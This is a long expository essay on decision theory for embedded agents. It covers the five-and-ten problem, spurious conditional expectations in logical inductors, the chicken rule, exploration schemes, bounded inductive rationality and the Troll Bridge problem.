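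The supposition that the agent takes the $10 also comes to resemble the supposition that a theorem is false. In 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Once the theorem was proved, anything followed from that supposition. Garrabrant and his co-authors see some reason to hope that a logical inductor has sensible beliefs about such suppositions before they are refuted, but they have not proved it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same criterion, lists this as an open question.

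## Why a defined conditional expectation can still be wrong

Premise 4 of the bounded-reasoner reply holds that conditional expectations are good enough to choose by, provided they are defined. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem has these credences:

- 0.999 that it takes the $5 and gets $5
- 0.0009 that it takes the $10 and gets nothing
- 0.0001 that it takes the $10 and gets $10

Its act credence for the $10 is 0.001, which is small but above zero, so it has a conditional expectation for each bill:

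Taking the $5: (0.999 × $5) / 0.999 = $5

Taking the $10: (0.0009 × $0 + 0.0001 × $10) / 0.001 = $1

The agent takes the $5, which confirms its forecast, so it never finds out that its estimate for the $10 is wrong.

Grading the agent's forecasts would not reveal the mistake either. One common method squares the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for what happened, 0 for what didn't) and adds up the results. When this agent takes the $5, its penalty is 0.001² + 0.0009² + 0.0001², or about 0.0000018. Moving the whole 0.001 to "takes the $10 and gets $10" would correct its estimate but raise that penalty slightly, to 0.000002.

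An agent less sure of its choice would do much worse on this test. If it has a credence of one half in taking each bill, and the same nine-to-one split between getting nothing and getting $10, its penalty when it takes the $5 is 0.455. It can remove nearly all of that penalty by learning to predict its own choice, without changing the nine-to-one split.

In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Eigil Rischel suggested that an agent can't reason its way out of a bad decision if its prior beliefs about its own decisions lack a "grain of truth". The agent above does have one, since it gives some credence to taking the $10 and getting $10, and that credence could grow if it ever saw this happen.

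### A trader that never has to pay

One might expect a good reasoner not to have such odd credences in the first place. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that a logical inductor can have them. In its version of the problem, the agent chooses once a day, and its utility is the amount it takes divided by 10:

```
U_n = A_n / 10

A_n = 5     if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10)
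A_n = 10    otherwise
```

Here E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) is the conditional expectation of U_n given that the agent takes the $5, calculated from the prices on day n. The correct values are 0.5 for the $5 and 1 for the $10, but Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent settles on the $5. Its construction is close to the standard one, except that a single trader starts with most of the wealth. That trader spends its money on conditional contracts, which keep the estimate for the $5 near 0.5 and the estimate for the $10 near 0.

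A conditional contract is a bet that counts only if some condition is true. If the condition is false, the contract is void and both sides get their money back. The traders in a logical inductor deal only in ordinary shares, but Sam Eisenstat pointed out in the comments that they can build conditional contracts from these. With the credences above, a share in "the agent takes the $10" costs 0.1 cents, and a share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" costs 0.01 cents. Suppose a trader buys one share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" and sells a tenth of a share in "the agent takes the $10". The two amounts cancel, so the trader pays nothing in advance. Its result depends on what the agent does:

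- If the agent takes the $5, all the shares are worthless, and the trader neither gains nor loses.
- If the agent takes the $10 and gets $10, the trader collects $1 and owes 10 cents, so it gains 90 cents.
- If the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing, the trader loses 10 cents.

The trader has in effect paid 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the $10 bill pays out and is void if the agent doesn't take the bill. This is a bargain for any trader that has worked out what a $10 bill is worth. Such traders would normally push the price up by buying, but the rich trader can afford to sell them as many contracts as they want, which keeps the price low. The agent therefore compares 0.5 with a number near 0 and takes the $5.

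Every contract about the $10 is then void. The well-informed traders get their money back without a profit, and the rich trader has lost nothing. It loses nothing on its contracts about the $5 either, because those are accurate. It can therefore do the same thing the next day. (Garrabrant assumes that the market learns each day's result by the following day. If it takes longer, the same trick works on a selection of days.)

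If the agent took the $10 even once, the rich trader would lose 90 cents on each contract it had sold at 10 cents. But those contracts keep the agent from taking the $10.

The market still counts as a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from bets that are always void.

A commenter, William_S, suggested changing the market so that whenever the agent faces a decision, some well-funded traders bet on every possible action. The credence in each action would then stay above some minimum, and William_S hoped this would make the rich trader lose its wealth. Eisenstat replied that it would not, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, and a nonzero credence that it will is not enough.

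This exchange bears on the bounded-reasoner reply. Suppose the extra traders keep the credence in taking the $10 at 0.3. The rich trader can still keep that credence split nine to one, with 0.27 for getting nothing and 0.03 for getting $10. The conditional expectation is again $1, so the agent takes the $5. The design makes premise 2 true, but premise 4 is still false.

### Whether proofs repair the estimate

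Eisenstat also described a repair for this example. The designer makes the logical inductor's credences follow the rules of propositional logic, which govern words such as "and", "or" and "if", and sets the probability of every sentence the inductor has already proved to exactly 1.

The repair works because the agent can easily prove the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10". This statement is false only if the agent takes the $10 and gets something else. The agent at the start of this section gives that outcome a credence of 0.0009, so its credence in the statement is 0.9991. Once the agent has proved the statement, its credence in it must be exactly 1, so its credence in taking the $10 and getting anything else must be 0. Any credence that remains in taking the $10 is then credence in taking it and getting $10, so the conditional expectation is $10.

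An ordinary logical inductor also becomes almost sure of the if-then statement, but that is not enough, because its credence in taking the $10 may be shrinking at the same time. Provability induction implies that this happens for an agent that always takes the $5. An error of 0.0009, which is negligible in a credence close to 1, is nine-tenths of a credence of 0.001.

Another commenter, cousin_it, noted that idealised agents that can settle any question about provability don't need a special safeguard. The fault may therefore lie in how the logical inductor approximates such an agent. Eisenstat agreed that proofs can solve the five-and-ten problem as the post states it, but said that the post uses the problem only as an illustration. The post is about decisions in which an agent cannot prove what each action leads to, at least with its computing power, and must generalise from experience.

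Most decisions have to be made without a proof of what each option will lead to. Someone choosing between two jobs, for example, can't prove which one they will enjoy more and has to rely on what they know about similar jobs. Eisenstat thought that extending the proof-based methods to such cases would take new ideas.

### When the evidence itself misleads

Experience can give an agent a conditional expectation that is accurate but still a bad guide to action. This problem is familiar from futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using prediction markets. For each policy, traders bet on how well things will go if the government adopts it, and bets on rejected policies are void.

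The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such prices don't measure causal effects. People with high vitamin D levels are less likely to die, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A market on whether a random person will die should therefore give a lower price if that person has high vitamin D, even if vitamin D does nothing. The price is a correct conditional probability, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone took vitamin D.

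The credences at the start of this section could come from a similar record. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 choices and deliberately taken the $5 in 9,990 of them. In the other ten, a loose wire jerked its arm towards the $10, and this destroyed the bill in nine of them. The frequencies are 0.999 for taking the $5, 0.0009 for taking the $10 and destroying it, and 0.0001 for taking the $10 intact. The agent is right to expect about $1 when it takes the $10, yet it would get $10 if it reached for the bill on purpose.

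Better calibration would not help this agent, because its belief is true of its past behaviour, unlike the false belief that the rich trader sustains. Soares and Fallenstein object that a conditional probability may reflect whatever could cause the agent to take an action, and their objection applies fully here. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem, though the loose-wire case suggests that the source of the randomness must not also affect the payoff.

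### How likely a rich trader is

A single trader with most of the wealth is an extreme assumption, and William_S asked whether it represents the underlying difficulty. Eisenstat agreed that it resembles a worst-case analysis, and said researchers use such cases because it is hard to work out in detail how a logical inductor's prices develop. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question.

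The same kind of market can lead the agent to take the $10 if it starts with a different distribution of wealth. The construction therefore shows that meeting the logical induction criterion does not prevent the failure, but not how often agents would fail.

People who use forecasts to make decisions face a milder version of the problem, even when no one holds most of the wealth. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks an expert what would happen under each option. An expert who wants only to be accurate gains by steering the decision-maker towards options that are easier to predict.

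Suppose project A succeeds 30% of the time and project B succeeds 50% of the time. The decision-maker will pick the project with the better forecast, and the expert's penalty is the square of the gap between that forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the expert forecasts honestly, the decision-maker picks B and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the expert instead gives B a 20% chance and A its true 30%, the decision-maker picks A and the expected penalty is only 0.21. Nobody can check the false forecast for B, because B is never tried.

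*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reports that when a decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can guarantee that forecasters do best by telling the truth. Truthful forecasting can be the best policy if the decision rule gives every option some chance of being chosen. Hudson's solution still lets the decision-maker pick the best option, but has several experts compete so that one expert's gain is another's loss. This removes their incentive to influence the choice.

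Garrabrant's rich trader needs no such incentive, because it loses nothing by keeping the estimate for the $10 low. In Hudson's example, the expert profits from the bad estimate, so the error is less of a coincidence. An agent might create the same incentive inside itself if it trains an internal forecaster only for accuracy and then always acts on the best forecast.

### Permitting the failure and causing it

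The agent at the start of this section was nearly certain that it would take the $5, but that alone doesn't explain its mistake, since an agent can be just as certain and choose well. Suppose it has a credence of 0.999 in taking the $10 and getting $10, and 0.001 in taking the $5 and getting $5. Its conditional expectations are $10 and $5, so it takes the $10, as it predicted.

The table combines each forecast with each belief about the $10. In every case, the agent correctly believes that the $5 pays $5.

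| Credence in taking the $10 | Belief about the $10 | Conditional expectation of the $10 | Choice | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% likely to pay nothing | $1 | $5 | right |
| 0.001 | certain to pay $10 | $10 | $10 | wrong |
| 0.999 | 90% likely to pay nothing | $1 | $5 | wrong |
| 0.999 | certain to pay $10 | $10 | $10 | right |

The agent's choice depends only on its belief about the $10. If that belief stays fixed, changing the forecast affects only whether the forecast comes true.

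An agent that learns to predict itself accurately may end up taking the $10, knowing what the bill is worth, or taking the $5 because of a bad estimate of the $10 that it never tests. Accurate self-prediction is equally consistent with both outcomes, so it does not by itself cause the failure. It does make the failure stable, because the agent's forecasts of its choice and its winnings both come true, so it has no error to learn from. An agent that keeps mispredicting its choice has a reason to re-examine its beliefs, and might correct its estimate of the $10 in the process.

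The failure happens only if something else pushes the estimate for the $10 below $5 and the agent's code chooses based on that estimate. The cause might be a rich trader, a forecaster with an incentive to mislead, or a record of accidents. The estimate stays low only if it is never corrected, either by a proof of what the $10 pays or by the agent taking the $10 and getting paid.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar result for a different kind of agent. Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that learns by weighing every environment a computer could approximate. It treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it predicts. In the variant they call joint AIXI, a single probability distribution covers both the agent's actions and everything it observes. To predict what follows an action, joint AIXI therefore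 has to condition on having taken that action.

Wyeth and Hutter test this agent's predictor in about the simplest environment possible, where action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident of this rule. No computer program could generate such a sequence, and in the proof an adversary in effect chooses it. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions. It isn't computable either, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever choose such a sequence.

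They also found a partial repair. The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because it allows for the possibility that the sequence stops. If a designer rescales them to add up to 1, a theorem shows that the predictor learns to predict the results of the agent's actions in any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever those actions are. But the theorem covers only actions the agent takes. If joint AIXI took the $5 every day, its predictor would learn that taking the $5 yields $5, and the theorem would put no limit on how wrong it could be about the $10.

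## Keeping the agent uncertain by rule or by random exploration

An agent that always takes the $5 never gets the evidence that would correct a bad estimate of the $10. Supporters of the bounded-reasoner reply expect the agent to stay uncertain about its choice because it hasn't finished reasoning. A designer can instead program the agent with a rule to take an action if it is confident that it won't.

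### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov worked out such a rule in 2011 for agents that search for proofs, and Slepnev published it with a proof in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it immediately takes that action. Otherwise, it looks for a proof of each action's utility and takes the action with the highest. Slepnev called the first step playing "chicken with the universe", which is why the rule is called the chicken rule. He also gave the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any statement is provable, so that no search runs out of time.

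The rule blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem:

1. From the world's code, the system proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10".
2. Suppose that it also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 0".
3. Together these imply that A() is not 10, so the system proves that as well.
4. The chicken rule then makes the agent take the $10, so the system has proved something false.

A sound system proves only true statements, so the supposition in step 2 must be wrong. The agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10. The argument from Löb's theorem works for the original program because a proof of the spurious statement would make the statement true, but here a proof would make it false.

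If the system is sound, the agent never takes an action because of the chicken rule, but the rule still limits what the system can prove. An outsider who trusts the system can work out that the agent takes the $10. The system cannot prove this, because it would then also prove that the agent does not take the $5, and the rule would make the agent take the $5.

In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Shmi objected that no agent can act contrary to its own algorithm. If an accurate analysis shows that the agent takes the $10, it takes the $10. Nesov replied that an agent looking at such an analysis does not yet know whether its situation is real or hypothetical. Its code can specify any response to any prediction, including doing the opposite. An agent that always does the opposite never sees a correct prediction of its choice.

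Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asked whether another design could also guarantee the best choice. The agents in this paper have an oracle and, for each action, go through the possible payoffs in a fixed order until they can prove that the action yields one of them. If the list for the $5 starts with $5 and the list for the $10 starts with $0, the agent takes the $5. If both lists start with the highest possible payoff, it takes the $10. Starting with the highest payoff has the same effect as the chicken rule, because an agent that could prove it won't take the $10 could also prove that the $10 pays the maximum, and would then take it. Benson-Tilsen proved that for these simple agents, no other order guarantees the best choice when the designer doesn't know the payoffs in advance. The paper nonetheless calls the strategy unappealing, because the agent undermines its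 self-knowledge, and leaves open whether an agent would delete the rule if it could.

Without an oracle, the rule can fail. Garrabrant pointed out in the same comments that a theorem prover with a haphazard search might never prove "I take the $5" but might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". A rule that checks only for the first sentence would miss the second, and the agent could still complete the argument from Löb's theorem. In the bounded-reasoner reply, limited computing power is supposed to protect the agent, but here it weakens the rule.

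### From proofs to credences

For an agent with credences, the simplest version of the rule is to take any action whose act credence is 0. *Troll Bridge*, a post about a problem in which the chicken rule makes logical reasoners go wrong, notes that this version matches the original if the agent gives credence 0 to exactly those statements it can refute. Under this rule, no option keeps a credence of 0, so the agent never has to divide by zero. Benson-Tilsen warned that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, the rule may raise the credence only to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

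This version makes premise 2 true but does not help make premise 4 true. The agent in the earlier example has a credence of 0.001 in taking the $10, and most of that credence is on cases where it gets nothing. Because the credence isn't 0, the rule does not apply. The agent expects only $1 from taking the $10, so it takes the $5.

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers a stronger version, in which the agent takes any action whose credence is below some small number ε. If ε is 0.01, the same agent takes the $10 bill, and receiving $10 is its first evidence against its estimate. The rule also eventually bankrupts the wealthy trader that keeps the estimate low. Whenever the agent neglects the $10 for long enough, its credence in taking it falls below ε, so it takes the bill and the trader loses money.

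From then on the agent normally takes the $10, but the rule now makes it take the $5 whenever its credence in doing so falls below ε, which happens repeatedly. If this happens on 1% of days, the agent averages 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5 = $9.95 a day.

Epsilon-exploration instead uses an outside source of randomness, such as a coin. The two methods are closely related, since an agent that acts against its own confident forecasts is also unpredictable to itself. According to *Troll Bridge*, the chicken rule keeps each action possible in the agent's logical reasoning, while exploration puts each action into its experience.

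When Garrabrant presented an exploring algorithm in the talk *What would I do*, Ben Pace asked whether it was a shame to need a strange special case that the agent only pretends it might carry out. Garrabrant agreed that the rule was awful but said the agent is not pretending, because it carries out the rule with probability ε.

### Whether a grain of uncertainty is enough

The commenter Gurkenglas suggests leaving a tiny probability of taking each bill, which seems cheaper. The agent chooses the two probabilities itself, assumes that its expected winnings are a linear function of them, and searches for a proof of which function is correct.

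Suppose the agent finds a spurious proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. It then gives the $10 the smallest probability it can, say 0.01. If the proof were right, the agent would average 0.99 × $5 = $4.95, but it would in fact average $4.95 + 0.01 × $10 = $5.05. Finding the proof would therefore make its conclusion false, and Löb's theorem would not apply.

When Garrabrant objected that this is really exploration, Gurkenglas clarified that the probability was meant to be infinitesimal. Events that unlikely never happen, and the agent keeps them in its calculations only to avoid dividing by zero. Garrabrant compared this to giving the agent an endless private string of random bits, telling it to explore if every bit is 0, and promising that the bits affect nothing else in the world. Conditioning on such an event amounts to the agent changing its own action from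 outside the world, so the designer has supplied the separation between agent and world that the agent was supposed to do without.

An agent that explores with infinitesimal probability also never learns what taking the $10 pays. If its estimate comes from a market with a wealthy trader, every contract conditional on taking the $10 stays void, however the agent describes its uncertainty. The agent has to take the $10 sometimes for its uncertainty to be justified and for experience to correct its estimate.

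Garrabrant's next example puts the uncertainty in a different place. The agent has a twin with the same source code, and each twin chooses between the $5 and the $10. A consistency checker gives both of them nothing if their choices differ. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the $10. The agent can prove two claims about its winnings:

- The twins always choose alike, so its expected winnings are 5 + 5p.
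- By Löb's theorem, its twin takes the $5. The agent therefore gets nothing if it takes the $10, and its expected winnings are 5 − 5p.

Garrabrant assumes that an agent with two conflicting functions takes the $5 by default. Both twins do this, which makes the claim about the twin true and completes the argument from Löb's theorem. The agent would ignore a proof about its own choice, because there is always a chance it will do something else. But this proof is about the twin, so the agent accepts it.

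Gurkenglas answered that the twin also has a chance of doing something else. If each twin explores independently with probability ε, they match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and the agent cannot prove that they always match. Taking the $10 then has an expected value very close to $10. This works if the twins really do explore with probability ε. But Gurkenglas had earlier said that the designer would set the bit that triggers exploration so that exploration never happens, while the agent still treats it as possible. An agent that can read its own code then has to stay uncertain about something it can look up. Garrabrant suggested two ways to repair the design, and both ended up with something like the chicken rule.

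### What exploration costs

Taking the $5 by mistake costs $5, but some mistakes are permanent. *Musings on Exploration* lists launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of trying a fatal action at each decision, it has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 decisions and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

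Garrabrant suggested that an agent could usually refrain from exploring and instead learn from simulated worlds in which its random bits came out differently. This works only if the rest of the world does not also learn from those simulations. Otherwise, other agents might reward or punish the agent in one world for what it does in another. One commenter on *Musings on Exploration* similarly suggested that an agent with a very large brain could simulate a slightly smaller agent facing the same two bills.

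*Musings on Exploration* predicts that a capable agent would delete its exploration step, and recommends exploring only when the agent expects the information to be worth the risk. This is sensible for an agent with good estimates, but an agent that starts out convinced that every departure from its routine leads to hell will expect no benefit from exploring and will never discover its mistake. Another commenter doubted that an agent would delete the step if it understood what the step was for, since without the chicken rule it might be unable to compare its options.

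### An action taken at random may have different results

When an agent explores, it learns what happens if it takes an action at random, which may differ from what happens if it takes the same action deliberately. The loose wire that destroyed the $10 bill was an extreme case, but even a well-built agent's random actions differ from its deliberate ones in how predictable they are.

*Two Major Obstacles* illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Each day the agent receives the bill it takes plus a bonus of $100 times its prior credence that it will take the $5. It gets $105 a day if it always takes the $5 and fully expects to, but only $10 a day if it always takes the $10 and fully expects to.

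Suppose the agent explores on 1% of days, and that its credences match its habits:

| Usual choice | Credence in taking the $5 | Winnings if it takes the $5 | Winnings if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the $5 | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| the $10 | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually takes the $5 wins $104 on most days. On the rare days it explores, it wins $109, because it set its credence before it knew it would explore. It learns that the $10 is worth $5 more and switches. Its credence in taking the $5 then falls, and most of the bonus disappears. When it occasionally tries the $5 again, it gets only $6, so it has no reason to switch back. As ε gets smaller, its usual winnings approach $10, though it could have won close to $105.

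Every conditional expectation in this example is well defined, and the agent has tested each one many times. On any given day, taking the $10 brings $5 more than taking the $5. A causal decision theorist could therefore defend taking the $10, much as they defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who thinks the agent should end up with $105 has to conclude that premise 4 can fail even when the agent has learned the right conditional expectations.

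In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a general result about agents that learn a value for each action by trial and error. They consider an agent that explores every action infinitely often, learns accurate values and increasingly takes the action with the highest value. If its policy settles down, each action it still takes must be the best one for an agent known to follow that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In the paper's version, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, so an exploring agent that settles down ends up with 5. Without exploration, the agent could settle on one box, because it would never see the apparent advantage of taking both, but it could also settle on any other fixed choice, including a bad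 one.

Their practical example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers cannot adapt to its choice, and careful driving may look better. But once drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often.

### When self-knowledge screens off the predictor

The bonus in the $105 example depends on a credence that the agent can look up before it acts. Once the agent knows that this credence is 0.99, it knows that the bonus is $99, and it learns nothing more about the bonus from its choice of bill. In probability terms, the credence screens off the choice from the bonus.

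Demski argued more generally, in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, that an EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem will eventually learn to take both boxes if the predictor foresees the agent's choice no better than the agent does. The agent's knowledge of its own choice then screens off any connection between that choice and the prediction. If the predictor knows more about the choice than the agent does, the connection remains, and the agent learns to take one box.

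The same applies to the two bills if the bonus is paid by a much better predictor that can foresee the days on which the agent explores. The agent gets $105 on days when it tries the $5 and $10 on days when it takes the $10, so it learns to take the $5. An agent's self-knowledge can therefore change what EDT recommends even while all its act credences stay strictly between 0 and 1. Against a fixed predictor, an EDT agent could take one box while it is poor at predicting itself and switch to taking both as it gets better at this.

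*Predictable Exploration* considers letting the agent explore in a way that others can predict, so that it learns what happens when it takes an action predictably. If the agent can also predict its exploration, its conditional expectations become unreliable again. One proposed compromise is for the agent to decide using an earlier stage of its logical inductor, which cannot predict the exploration, although others with more computing time can. But this earlier stage has had less computing time, so it may choose badly for other reasons.

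### Exploring less and less

An agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps making avoidable mistakes forever. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits its idea to Garrabrant, lets the rate shrink towards zero, but the rate cannot shrink too fast. If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ on day n, the expected number of explorations over all time is 1, and a wealthy trader can survive that many losses. With probability 1/n, the rate still tends to zero, but the expected number of explorations is infinite.

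Even a 1/n chance of exploring on day n is unsafe if some days matter more than others. A trader could interfere only on days 2, 4, 8 and so on, when the chances of exploring are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected number of explorations on those days is again only 1. The solution is to give every efficiently computable infinite set of days its own share of exploration, so that the expected number of explorations in each set is infinite. The overall rate can still tend to zero. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* found a gap in the obvious proof when the agent learns very late whether it explored, and a later update filled it by assuming a limit on the delay for a suitable set of days. The agent still tries every action infinitely often, so it will eventually take a fatal action if one is available.

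### Testing promises instead of estimating every option

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* proposes a standard of rationality that needs no act credences. An agent faces a series of decisions, and each time it chooses an option and estimates what it will receive. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

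- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem settles on the $5 and expects $5 a day. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" predicts a higher reward each day, so the agent has to test it. Each test pays the predicted $10, so the hypothesis never builds up a shortfall, and the agent can reject it on only finitely many days. After that, the agent's estimate must be at least $10. Because it must not overestimate its reward in the long run, it has to take the $10 on all but a vanishing proportion of days.

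Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder determines the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so a hypothesis that starts with nothing can eventually afford to bid.

A wealthy hypothesis cannot keep the agent taking the $5 for long. To outbid a rival that offers $9 for control and recommends the $10, it has to pay more than $9 and gets back only $5, so it loses more than $4 each time. The wealthy trader in Garrabrant's market could bet for free that an untaken action would go badly, whereas a hypothesis in the auction can make promises only about the action it recommends, and it pays if the promise is false.

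The theory guarantees that if the agent can efficiently identify an option whose reward is at least some amount, its long-run average reward will be at least that amount. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, taking one box is such an option, so the agent learns to take it. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards are random, or look random to any method within the relevant computing limits. For example, the agent learns to value a bet on remote binary digits of π at its average reward if those digits are unpredictable in this sense.

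The guarantee is weaker in the $105 example. Suppose a separate logical inductor supplies the credence that sets the bonus. Taking the $5 on a given day guarantees only $5, because the bonus could be zero, while taking the $10 guarantees at least $10. The theorem therefore guarantees the agent an average of at least $10, far less than $105. Two such agents playing against each other can learn to cooperate even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each would gain by betraying the other, but the theory also allows many other outcomes, including mutual betrayal.

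Oesterheld and colleagues do not require the agent to randomise, but it still has to test hypotheses by acting on them. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a huge reward for an irreversible action, the agent will eventually take that action to test it. The theory also judges each decision by its immediate reward, so it ignores any damage the action does to later decisions. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, so an agent that meets the two bills once, with no earlier choices to learn from, may take either.

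## The Troll Bridge problem

The chicken rule and random exploration both keep an agent uncertain of its choice, so its conditional expectations are always defined. Sam Eisenstat devised a problem in which such an agent still refuses a good option because it can prove the option is bad. Demski described several versions of the problem in *Troll Bridge*.

An agent wants to cross a river. It gets +10 if it crosses the bridge safely and 0 if it takes a worse route through the stream. A troll under the bridge has read the agent's source code and blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", in which case the agent gets −10. An agent that crosses because it expects to gain from crossing is safe.

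Which reasons count as dumb depends on the agent's design. In the first version, the agent searches for proofs of each action's utility, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's formal system is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is a contradiction. The agent therefore can't prove that the bridge is safe, and an agent that acts only on proofs can reasonably stay off it. Strangely, it also proves that the bridge would blow up if it crossed.

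### How the agent talks itself out of crossing

An agent with credences should be able to accept a small risk. In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent follows three rules, in this order:

1. If its credence in crossing is 0, it crosses.
2. If its credence in staying is 0, it stays.
3. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if the two are equal.

The first two rules are a form of the chicken rule. The agent gives credence 1 to everything its formal system proves and credence 0 to everything the system refutes. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1.

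Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument has the same shape as the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem:

1. Suppose that B is provable. The agent's credence in B is then 1.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either its credence in crossing is 0, or crossing has the higher conditional expectation.
3. Crossing can't have the higher conditional expectation. An agent certain of B gives no credence to crossing and getting anything except −10, so if crossing has a conditional expectation at all, it is −10. Staying is worth 0.
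4. The agent must therefore be crossing because its credence in crossing is 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true.

This reasoning can be carried out within the formal system, so the system proves □B → B. By Löb's theorem, it also proves B. The agent is then certain that it will get −10 if it crosses, so it stays.

The agent is not certain that it will stay, however. It can't rule out that its system refutes "I cross", because a system that proves that it can't prove some sentence has in effect proved its own consistency. Suppose the agent gives this possibility a credence of 0.001:

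| Possibility | Credence | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays | 0.999 | 0 |
| The agent crosses because of rule 1 | 0.001 | −10 |
| The agent crosses because it expects to gain | 0 | +10 |

The conditional expectation of crossing is (0.001 × −10) / 0.001 = −10. Premise 2 of the bounded-reasoner reply is true of this agent, since it assigns both acts credences strictly between 0 and 1, but premise 4 is false. In the earlier examples, agents undervalued the $10 because of a wealthy trader or a loose wire, whereas here the agent's design and valid reasoning are enough to make it undervalue crossing.

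The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose being blown up is only 0.000001 worse than staying. Step 3 still works, because it requires only that being blown up is worse than staying. With a gain of 10 for crossing safely, even a one in a million chance of success would be enough reason to cross, but the agent stays because its credence in crossing safely is exactly 0.

Greater confidence in its own logic doesn't help the agent either. If its credence in the second possibility fell from 0.001 to one in a billion, that possibility would still account for all of its credence in crossing. The ratio would be the same, so on the supposition that it crosses, the agent would still be certain that something has gone wrong.

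A commenter, Stuart, objected that the proof-based argument depends on what the agent does by default when its search finds nothing useful, and that the argument fails if the default is to cross. Demski replied that the troll's condition can change so that the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. Demski also thought it would be worrying in itself if an agent's good sense depended on its default.

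### Agents that learn by crossing

Having the agent occasionally cross at random to see what happens does not avoid the problem, because a random crossing also counts as crossing for a dumb reason. In the version for exploring agents, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses because it is exploring, and also when its logic is inconsistent.

The agent now faces the bridge again and again. Suppose it can prove that crossing on a given round yields −10. Then it won't cross deliberately, so if it crosses on that round, it must be exploring or following the chicken rule. The troll punishes both, so the agent gets −10. A proof that crossing is bad would again make crossing bad, so by Löb's theorem the agent proves that crossing is bad.

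After that, what the agent observes is consistent with the proof. If it explores on 1% of rounds and tosses a coin each time to decide whether to cross, it crosses on about one round in 200, and the bridge blows up every time. Its expected payoff conditional on crossing then matches what happens when it crosses, although it would get +10 if it crossed because it expected to gain.

A logical inductor may take a long time to reach this point. According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent that uses one can cross safely for many rounds, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then find the proof and stop crossing. The earlier safe crossings don't contradict the proof, because it covers only rounds late enough for the inductor's credences to reflect what the inductor can prove. Demski sketched the argument in 2017 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, where he credited the ideas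 mainly to Eisenstat and said he had not checked the sketch in detail.

That post is mainly about an agent that uses an early stage of its logical inductor to choose a policy for using the conclusions of a later stage. This agent learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, but it still fails at the bridge. As long as the early stage keeps growing, however slowly, it eventually finds the proof.

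### Whether limited computing power helps

A supporter of the bounded-reasoner reply could object that a real agent might never find such a proof. One reader of *Troll Bridge* made this objection precise by distinguishing two meanings of □. If □ means "provable by someone", step 3 fails, because an agent that hasn't found the proof may still expect to gain by crossing. If □ means "provable by this agent within its limits", the agent can prove only finitely many things, and Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply.

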